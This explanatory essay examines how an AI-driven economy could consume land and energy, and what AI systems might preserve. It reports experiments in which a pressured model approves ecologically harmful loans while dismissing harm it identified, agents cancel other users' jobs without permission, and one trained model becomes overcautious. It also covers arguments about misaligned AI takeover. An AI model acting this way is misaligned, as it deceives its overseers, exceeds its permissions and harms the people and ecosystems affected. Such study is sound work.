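Replacing horses with tractors freed the cropland that had grown the horses' feed. An AI economy would replace many human workers with machines that also need land, mostly to supply their electricity. These machines use very little land today, but projections of their future needs range from a tiny fraction of the planet to all of it. Some researchers doubt that people will still be directing the economy by then.

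### What AI uses today

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Data centres built mainly for AI increased their consumption by 50%. The total, which includes data centres that store email and stream films, is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

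Data centres cover little land. About 60% of 93 large American data centres stand on former farmland, forest, shrubland or other undeveloped land, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised in *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert* (Davis, 2026). The United States had nearly 100 of the very largest kind in September 2026, with 120 under construction and another 460 planned. Graddy-Lovelace (2026) writes in *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* that more than a third of the American data centres now planned or under construction will displace farmland, tens of thousands of acres in total. That could completely change a farming district, but even 100,000 acres would be less than 0.03% of the country's nearly 400 million acres of cropland.

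Generating power for data centres can take much more land than the computers do. According to the IEA, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027. A recent American solar farm generates roughly one gigawatt-hour per hectare each year. At that rate, powering all the world's data centres in 2025 would have taken about 485,000 hectares of solar farms, which is 0.003% of the world's land and about as much forest as people clear every 16 days. Gas plants need less land, and some American developers who face long waits for a grid connection are building their own gas plants.

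### A plan to preserve 99% of the world

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, imagines a much larger AI economy that hardly touches most of the Earth. The group calls this scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

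Despite the delay, governments in the scenario still have to limit growth to one doubling a year, which they do by issuing tradable permits for computing power. Even with this limit, world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. By 2036 robots run strip mines and city-sized factories in special industrial zones. Many people live in arcologies, which combine a skyscraper with a shopping mall and stand on pleasant sites surrounded by nature. The remaining 99% of the world is a historic or nature preserve.

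Paris and New York count as preserves and look much as they did in 2025, but with more tourists. So 99% is the share of the world that stays as it was, whether or not it is wild. A soybean farm might count if it remained one. This makes the figure less surprising than it seems next to the 18% of land in protected and conserved areas today.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, the critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scenario never explains why people would leave the places that become preserves. An arcology might be the cheapest place to live on a government dividend, but some families would refuse to go. If markets decided what to keep, the richest communities would probably preserve themselves, and their view of history would prevail.

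The essay also raises doubts about who would pay for upkeep. Old places are expensive to work in, while arcologies and factories keep getting cheaper to build, so somebody would need a good reason to spend scarce resources on a medieval roof. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is local and unwritten, and communities may not want to share it with outsiders' machines. One reply was that AI would do the upkeep, and that if it couldn't, the economy probably wouldn't be changing fast enough to make the problem urgent. This reply is fairly persuasive for roofs and footpaths, but not for languages.

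According to another reply, zoning already turns most inhabited places into preserves, at least compared with the pace of building in the industrial zones. If so, the 99% would depend largely on existing planning laws. This worried the essay's writer, because the scenario puts arcologies where zoning can't block them, which sets a precedent for avoiding the same laws elsewhere.

The commenter who expected early superhuman AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface thought that minerals and energy would run short before land did. The commenter gave no calculation and limited the claim to the period when people can still overrule AI, but the guess is reasonable for the early years. Solar farms on 1% of the world's land would generate about 149,000 terawatt-hours a year, five times the electricity the world uses now.

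### The arithmetic of doubling

If the economy and its electricity use both grew 200-fold, and solar farms supplied all the electricity, they would cover about 38% of the world's land. The scenario can preserve 99% of the land only if energy use grows much more slowly than output, the power comes from a more compact source, or most of the industry is elsewhere.

Growth can use up a supply that looks inexhaustible, and people tend to notice late. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) therefore propose that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while its economy grows exponentially. Once use reaches an eighth, three more doublings would exhaust the supply. If use grows by 3.5% a year, as iron use has since the early industrial revolution, each doubling takes 20 years. People would then have 60 years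 after reaching the limit to stop needing new materials, or three years if use doubled annually.

The one-eighth rule is less strict than it seems, because an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. At 3.5% annual growth, people wouldn't use that much for 400 years. But a millionfold increase is only 20 doublings, so at one doubling a year they would reach the limit in 20 years. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has perhaps ten times the asteroid belt's resources, but adding it would allow little more than three further doublings.

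Elvis and Milligan want the rule mainly so that later generations don't run out of materials, rather than for the sake of the asteroids. The French law that restored mountain forests likewise had a practical purpose, which was to prevent floods. Elvis and Milligan would let people set their rule aside once growth had ended or could be reliably stopped.

The same arithmetic applies to land on Earth. The table shows how long industry would take to spread if the land it used grew at a constant rate.

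| Yearly growth in land used | Years from 1% to one eighth of all land | Years from 1% to all land | Years from 0.0001% to all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 73 | 134 | 402 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 | 53 |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 20 |

If the land used by industry doubled every year, it would grow from 1% of the total to all of it in under seven years. The last column starts from 0.0001%, the lowest figure the LessWrong commenter considered likely. Starting there instead of at 1% would delay full coverage by only 13 years. Estimates of what early AI will need are therefore a poor guide to how much land will be left later, unless something slows the growth.

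Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make a similar calculation for energy. If demand grows at a rate r, it reaches a fixed limit in time k/r, where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to current demand. One of their limits is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from fusion or fossil fuels adds to the heat that arrives from the Sun. They estimate that waste heat would bring the planet to the boiling point of water if energy use grew about 22,000-fold, which makes k about 10. That would take 333 years at 3% annual growth and 67 years at 15%.

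No forest would survive anything close to that limit. By the same formula, waste heat would warm the planet by 3°C after about 189 years at 3% growth and 38 years at 15%. Solar power largely avoids this problem because it uses sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway, but at 15% growth, energy demand would equal all of that sunlight after about 60 years.

But the simple formula applies 15% growth to all the energy the world uses, starting today, while that figure is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use. Nachtrieb and Smith also treat 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 as AI's share, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that figure for all data centres. Even if AI did use 1.5% of the world's electricity, its demand would take about 40 years at 15% growth to match the world's total energy use today. The boiling point would then be 107 years away instead of 67.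 Their computer simulation handles this better by letting AI's demand grow at 15% and all other demand at 2%. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100.

Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper concludes that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Anyone can check its arithmetic, so the conflict of interest matters less than the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate for decades. The IEA forecast implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 14% a year until 2030, so 15% is realistic for now. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that high energy prices, more efficient hardware or a shortage of training data might slow AI's growth long before it reached a physical limit.

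### What could stop the spread

Growth in output uses up land only if the economy comes to occupy more of it. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. AI's total energy use has still risen, because more people use AI and because reasoning, video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Higher crop yields can lead to the same kind of rebound. But over about a year, the major AI companies' revenue grew fivefold, while the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by half.

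If that relationship held, electricity use would rise by only about 0.25% for each 1% rise in revenue. If the whole economy behaved like this and land use rose in line with electricity use, a 200-fold increase in output would less than quadruple the land that industry used. But as output kept growing, industry would still eventually take all the land unless its land use stopped rising with output. With output doubling every year, industry would spread from 1% of the land to all of it in 27 years instead of seven.

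One year of revenue from a few companies is also weak evidence about a whole economy. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise the world's energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035, but it expects that growth mostly in rich countries and knowledge-based services. An economy in which robots dig mines and build more robots would probably need far more energy and land per dollar of output.

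Industry could also move into space. *AI 2040* describes most of the robot economy moving there, which the LessWrong essay calls optimistic because people would still need goods and services where they live. Even if some industry stayed on Earth, the option of moving to space could reduce the pressure on land, because a developer will pay no more for a site than it saves compared with the next best one. If a data centre would cost $100 million a year more to run in orbit than on 1,000 hectares of forest, its owner would pay up to $100,000 a hectare each year for the forest. If cheaper rockets cut the difference to $1 million, the owner would pay at most $1,000 a hectare each year. The forest could then survive without legal protection if it were worth more than that to the people who love it.

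Otherwise, something has to limit growth or land use directly. Plan A's permits limit how fast the economy grows but not how large it gets, so they slow industry's expansion without determining how much land it finally takes. A limit also has to last through changes of government. Elvis and Milligan think Belovezhskaya Pushcha, an ancient forest in eastern Europe, survived the twentieth century because Soviet planners could overrule everybody else. That system is gone, and they report that much of the forest is now at risk.

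### Whose demand steers production

Space and limits help the forest only if whoever directs the economy wants to use them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

The argument starts from why the economy serves people. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn money, and the customer has earned some too. Wages make up around 60% of US output, and consumer spending around 70%. People influence the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or buy fair-trade coffee, but they influence it far more without trying, because firms need workers and customers.

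AI could weaken both kinds of influence. As it becomes better and cheaper than human labour, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Workers no longer receive most of the income, so they have less to spend. AI systems also take over decisions about investment and suppliers. More and more production then serves machines, for instance by building computing infrastructure, and AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

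Kulveit and colleagues think governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with AI would depend on citizens much less, so it might have less reason to step in on their behalf. This already happens to some extent in states that live on oil revenue, where rulers who don't need to tax people can more easily ignore them.

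Culture could change in the same direction. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, that check weakens. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped to create. A company that wanted a forest's land might use such a system to make people content with a simulated forest, much as Martin Krieger proposed to do with plastic trees.

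Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities, and relative disempowerment, in which they grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Relative disempowerment could be enough to lose a forest, because someone who becomes ten times richer can still lose an auction to a bidder who has become a thousand times richer. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making traditional art and sharing knowledge but little influence over the states they live in.

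The economy as a whole could move away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. What the systems valued would still matter, because they would be making many of the decisions.

### Replies from ownership and voting

People may not need wages to direct an economy, as long as they own it. *Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, gives Qatar as an example. Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce there, and most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Citizens can retire as early as 50, and their pensions start at over $5,700 a month. If everyone had a share in the robots, all of humanity might live as Qatar's citizens do.

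Qatar shows that a small group can live very well on other people's work. But it is also the kind of state Kulveit and colleagues have in mind when they warn about oil revenue. Its citizens can't vote out their ruler, so they stay rich only as long as he shares the money. The comparison also assumes that the workers never gain much power of their own, which may be harder to guarantee when the workers are machines that make most of the decisions.

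Ownership protects the forest better than income alone, because an owner doesn't have to outbid anyone and can refuse to sell. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn 30% a year on it. One reinvests everything he earns. The other spends a third of her earnings, partly on her forest, so her wealth grows by only 20% a year. After twenty years he is five times as rich as she is, but she is 38 times as rich as when she started and can easily keep the forest.

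But her position depends on property law. If the government taxes land on its market value, her tax bill rises with what he would pay for the forest. He can also afford more lobbyists than she can. Competition favours owners like him too. Even if machines never own anything, people who spend little on things that earn nothing come to hold most of the wealth over time.

People without property could still vote to protect the forest. Plan A pays every citizen a dividend. Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that no single company could use its AI to manipulate elections, because many companies in several countries would offer similar AI under strict transparency rules. Kulveit and colleagues consider this kind of objection, that politics and the economy can correct each other. They answer that the two can also influence each other harmfully, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape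 laws and public attitudes. Redistribution also makes people depend on the government for their income just as it stops needing their taxes.

This seems right about the danger but too confident about how governments behave. Retired people in rich democracies pay less tax than workers and receive large pensions, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. Elections give governments a reason to listen even to people who contribute little. However, retired people have working children and live in states that still need human officials and soldiers, so their example doesn't show what happens when a government needs nobody, and no country has tested that.

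### Caps and enough

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and colleagues argue that the goal of endless growth is itself the danger. A company can't expect its AI to respect limits in an economy where companies profit from ignoring them. The researchers propose limits on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing power, and taxes that make AI companies pay for environmental damage. A cap on total energy use would prevent rebound, in which efficiency gains lead people to use more energy.

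They also want AI systems to satisfice instead of optimizing. A system that satisfices tries to meet several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. Their model is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks what the planet can bear, including a limit on land conversion. The aim is to stay between the two rings.

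Satisficing would remove much of the pressure that an optimizer puts on legal limits. A firm that has reached its profit target gains nothing by lobbying to open a park to development. But satisficing protects only what its standards cover, and the Doughnut has no standards for old villages or small languages.

People who favour growth can reply that caps might block technologies that would spare nature. According to one commenter on the LessWrong essay, farms could move indoors and use much less land if electricity and labour were plentiful. Solar panels might take up most of the land saved, so saving land this way probably requires a more compact source of energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which is similar in percentage terms to the extra demand it expects from AI-driven growth.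 It also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than such growth does. Many countries began to regain forest as they became rich, so stopping growth early could leave poorer ones at the stage where they clear the most forest.

The pro-growth reply is convincing for growth that brings poor countries up to the level of rich ones. It offers little evidence about a world economy 200 times its present size, which is far outside any country's experience. An energy cap is also an indirect way to save a forest, since a small amount of energy is enough to clear a large area. A cap on converting natural land would protect the forest directly and leave companies free to grow in deserts, in orbit or on land they already use, although it wouldn't prevent the problem of waste heat.

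Either cap would have to cover most countries, or industry would move to those without one. That may be practical for computing, at least. Rodriguez and Cox report the Plan A team's estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The team also estimates that the equipment to verify these declarations would add no more than 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Satellites can already check whether a forest is standing, so the harder part of a land cap would be persuading governments to agree.

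## Experiments and arguments about what AI systems would preserve

A ban on clearing land would be easier to sustain if the AI systems that manage land preferred to leave forests standing. The systems that might run a much larger economy don't exist yet, so researchers study the language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents.

### What language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one wouldn't look like a preference.

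They then tested whether a single ranking could explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

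Such rankings predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Nobody had designed these rankings, and some were unwelcome. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If values do emerge in this way, AI systems could come to want to keep forests or to be indifferent to them.

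But a model's ranking of outcomes can help protect a forest only if it affects what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method with seven models and found similarly consistent rankings, including when the outcomes were saving the lives of animals of different species. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition. The models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges preferred that work to work done for low-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged a model to do well, its work won 76.8% of comparisons.

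So the rankings don't seem to make models try harder. They might still affect which option a model picks, which matters more to whether a forest is preserved. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

Other critics doubt that a model has one ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. Surveys about nature support this. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all gave answers that favoured harmony with nature. But the instruction "You are a tax accountant" made their answers more human-centred.

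In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German government survey to 31 models. Nineteen expressed more environmental concern than the average German, and only four expressed less on both of the survey's measures. However, when users described their own outlook, the models' answers shifted towards it, so a conservationist and a finance director could get different advice about the same forest.

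Models' answers also seem sympathetic to animals. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), seven models scored between 1.84 and 3.30 on a scale of prejudice against other species, while people averaged 3.64. Those models are now old, and the scale measures opinions, not decisions.

An AI agent that managed a forest would also have to judge how much its owner cared about the trees. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what people would pay for various items. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, that person should value the second item plus $20 as much as the first. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, so an agent told that its owner loves a forest might make different decisions depending on how somebody phrased the question.

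### Decisions under pressure

Northen and Wang (2026) tested decisions more directly in *Teach reality, not ethics* by having a model play a risk analyst who decides whether to finance development projects. Twenty-seven of the 47 proposals would do serious, lasting ecological harm for a modest gain, although a cheaper alternative was available. The proposals never named the harm. One described a deep-sea coral bank only as a place where a test tow had brought up stiff, branching "bushes" and brittle "vases".

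The model, Qwen3.6-27B, declined 99% of these proposals without pressure. It declined 16% after the researchers told it that its only measure of success was the volume of financing it approved, and that they would decommission it if it missed its target. They also trained a second version of the model on documents about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another.

| Instructions to the model | Harmful proposals declined by the original | Declined after extra training |
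|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| One measure of success and a threat of decommissioning | 16% | 72% |
| The same, plus an order to talk green but follow the numbers | 4% | 53% |

The original model could still recognise the harm. In its memo on the coral bank, it wrote that the description strongly suggested coral, called the concern "irrelevant to our current operational mandate", and approved the loan. Optimization theory predicts harm to things left out of an objective, and that happened here even though the model had identified the coral.

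The extra training helped a great deal, but the trained model invented facts in about a quarter of the responses checked, compared with a sixth for the original, and was more often too cautious about sound projects. Northen and Wang work for Bioaligned Labs, which develops this kind of training. They also didn't test whether training on other subjects would have worked as well at this model size, though on a much smaller model, similar documents without the ecology didn't help.

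Some newer models may need less help to avoid harmful choices. In a separate test of how to allocate a quota, Qwen3.8-27B made harmful choices in only 11 of 300 decisions before any extra training. But Northen and Wang also report that roughly twenty models in a companion study expressed strong concern for nature, then made harmful choices in most of the irreversible cases when under pressure.

Even where the training works, the AI may not value nature for its own sake. The documents describe living systems as useful, including as a source of materials and algorithms for AI. In the essay *A Plan B for AI Safety*, Northen acknowledges that a powerful AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions might then exploit living systems for its own ends. He thinks such an AI would still be better than one that saw no value in biology. That may be true while organisms remain poorly understood,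 but a system that had recorded everything useful about a forest would have less reason to keep it.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

Land and fisheries often have many users, so groups of AI agents could destroy something that each would like to keep. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing game, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and talk, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

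If the group catches 50 tons a month, the fish stock fully recovers each month and the group catches 600 tons in a year. If it tries to catch 60, the 40 tons left after the first month grow to 80, and the 20 left after the second grow to 40. The group catches those 40 in the third month, leaving no fish and a total catch of 160 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and two similar ones, about grazing sheep and polluting a river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53% of runs, while many models exhausted it in the first month. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource less, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way also helped. When a selfish newcomer joined GPT-4o's groups, their success rate fell to 33%.

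These models are now far behind the best, but scarcity is still a problem in a later version of the game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote and enforced their own fishing rules, with penalties for catching too many fish. The rules raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few to feed everyone.

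None of this shows that an agent values fish for their own sake. Agents that leave fish in the lake so they can catch more later treat the lake as capital. GovSim's efficiency score counts unused capacity as a loss, so a group that never fished would keep the lake full and score zero. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise defines cooperation as extracting the resource without depleting it.

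The last month would be a better test. Suppose the agents know that the game ends after twelve months and care only about their catch. They should take 50 tons a month for eleven months and then all 100 tons in the last, for a total of 650. If they left fish in the lake at the end, that would be some evidence that they valued the fish for another reason, though they might also have miscounted the months.

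Agents can also leave a resource alone by mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents failed to fully use a resource after its capacity grew. A forest that survived for this reason would survive through neglect, and better coordination could lead agents to destroy it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people, running 77 scenarios with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. In others, patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic, programmers' agents tried to merge code before a deadline, or personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The table compares one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that can talk to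 each other.

| Setting, with Claude Opus 5 | Measure | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

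In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams had particular trouble with the computing budget. As they grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 never did.

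The resources in these experiments were money, time and computing power, so there was nothing to preserve, and the ideal plan was to use them as productively as possible. But the results matter for land because a landowner, a developer and a conservation group might each have a loyal AI agent and still reach a worse outcome than one they could have agreed on.

Better instructions closed much of the gap. At the clinic, they raised the Opus 5 team's success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But good coordination would help preserve a forest only if somebody had told the agents to keep it, because a well-coordinated team told to maximize output would clear the land faster.

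### Rules that developers write

Developers can try to build such orders into their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world. It also tells Claude to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally and whether a harm can be reversed. OpenAI's Model Spec tells AI agents to limit unintended side effects, especially irreversible ones, though that rule mainly concerns ordinary computer work.

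Most of this works more like a factor to be weighed against others than like a legal limit. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but clearing a forest isn't on it. A company with a lawful project and a good commercial reason could therefore expect Claude's help. This is sensible for a general assistant, since people need to build houses and grow food, but it gives a particular forest much less protection than a park law would.

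Some people want firmer rules. Garry Rogers' *A progress note from Phase One, April 2026* (2026) describes a personal project to give a model ecological limits that it will never cross. When asked about a plan involving gene drives and herbicide, the model identified serious problems but didn't refuse to support it, which Rogers counts as a failure. It is difficult to decide which harms the limits should cover, because a rule against all irreversible damage to nature would forbid most new roads.

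A built-in rule has an advantage over a park boundary because it applies wherever people use the model. But a developer can rewrite it without legislative approval, and customers can switch to a model that lacks it. The pressure experiments also show that a model can express a value and then stop acting on it when somebody gives it a target.

### Why a wish to preserve might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider the wish to preserve nature a human quirk and doubt that superintelligent AI would share it. They expect AI systems to end up with strange desires of their own.

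Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a humanlike wish to preserve things wouldn't keep them as they are. People's concern for nature depends on their other values, which is why they favour some species over others. Many would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that spread malaria. With good enough technology, people might also alter parasitic insects whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that the insects numb their victims or lay their eggs in plants instead.

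An AI might treat people the same way. If it disapproved of some human states of mind, it might keep humanity going but breed people without loneliness or music. It could similarly preserve a forest but remove or redesign every species it disliked.

Being useful or interesting to an AI wouldn't be enough to protect people either. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. The same problem arises for an AI that wants truth or beauty, because people living as they please are probably not the most efficient source of either.

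The surveys of language models count somewhat against the first part of this argument. Today's models learned from human writing, and they express human attitudes to nature rather than alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that expressing an attitude is different from having a drive, and the results under pressure give that reply some support. Their second point seems stronger. Parks departments already cull deer and poison invasive rats, so a more powerful guardian would probably intervene more.

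### How much concern would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks AI systems that cared very little about people could still spare them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers what would happen if misaligned AI systems seized nearly all power. He agrees that people would probably die if the systems had no reason to spare them, mostly as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would delay that expansion by less than a month, or at worst less than a year. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth of what the systems could eventually reach.

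Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. They might care slightly themselves, or other powerful beings might reward them for it. He sees a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or competing too fiercely to spare anything. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that they would have a small motivation and that it would be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die, partly because the takeover itself could be violent.

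In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes a related argument from some optimists, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily give the money, but he has no reason to unless he wants to.

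The amount of sunlight the builders would give up also depends on the engineering. If the collectors couldn't turn aside as Earth passed, the builders would have to leave a gap along its whole orbit. That gap would take up about 0.004% of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times as much as a gap that moved with Earth, and the equivalent share of Arnault's wealth would rise to about $7 million. The sunlight given up would still be far below a billionth of the light from all the stars in the galaxy, which is closer to the total Greenblatt has in mind.

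Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both think an AI could easily spare the resources to save people, but they disagree about whether training is likely to leave it with any direct concern for them. Greenblatt thinks a little concern is likely, while Yudkowsky expects none that would help. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with no concern for people probably wouldn't save them.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes also objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's wealth on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, a billionth of the universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about something else could prefer to keep the galaxy.

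As with the country dividing its land between development and forest, the result depends on the form of the objective. An AI that simply adds up its goals devotes no resources to Earth if its own projects count for slightly more. If its objective uses logarithms instead and gives Earth a weight of a billionth, the AI devotes about a billionth of its resources to Earth. Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of concern that would lead an AI to make small sacrifices in practice. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people who try to maximize total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

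*Utility Engineering* provides a little evidence for his side, because logarithmic curves often fitted the models' choices about numbers of lives well. But the models gave up nothing by making those choices. The commenter is right that slight concern isn't enough by itself, and nobody knows which kind of objective a far more capable system would acquire from training.

Preserving a forest would require more concern from an AI than preserving people would, because the AI could keep everyone in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or preserve only digital copies of their minds. Greenblatt suggests that keeping the copies might take a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI willing to use a hundred-billionth would then preserve the minds but not the forest.

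In an online discussion of *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (plex, 2024), plex put the chance of nature surviving an AI that killed every human below 0.1%, because living things need sunlight and atoms that the AI could use. Owen Cotton-Barratt guessed about 1%, since he thought conservation might be a simple enough goal for an AI to learn even if its other goals went wrong. His figure rose to tens of percent if a few people survived, and Greenblatt noted that survivors with even a tiny amount of resources could preserve some nature themselves. These are guesses, but they suggest that nature's best chance after an AI takeover may be the survival of people who value it.

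### Whether a well-meaning AI should keep nature wild

Even an AI that did exactly what people wanted might not leave nature alone, because some people think wild animals suffer too much. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. In a stable population, only about two of the offspring she produces in her lifetime survive to breed, and nearly all the rest die young. If even a small fraction of young wild animals can feel pain, there may be more misery in nature than happiness.

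The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2010 that we would have reason to let predatory species die out if we could do so without causing more harm. If only suffering counts, Routley's last people might even be doing good by humanely killing all the wild animals. Many environmentalists find this appalling because they value species and ecosystems, which depend on animals eating one another. The philosopher Mark Sagoff concluded in 1984 that an environmentalist can't also be an animal liberationist.

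Some people who worry about animal suffering take comfort from human selfishness. If people settle other planets, they will probably want the space and energy for themselves and their descendants, not for new jungles where animals would suffer. But the same selfishness threatens the jungles that already exist. A possible compromise is to keep Earth's wild places and not create more elsewhere. A rich civilization would give up very little by doing this, though it wouldn't help the animals suffering on Earth.

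An AI could also try to help animals without removing them. European governments already scatter vaccine baits to protect wild foxes from rabies, mainly for people's benefit, and machines could extend such care to other diseases, hunger and perhaps birth rates. This would be easier to defend than abolishing predators. But many people value wilderness because nobody manages it, and a forest that kept all its trees would no longer be wild if machines looked after every animal in it.
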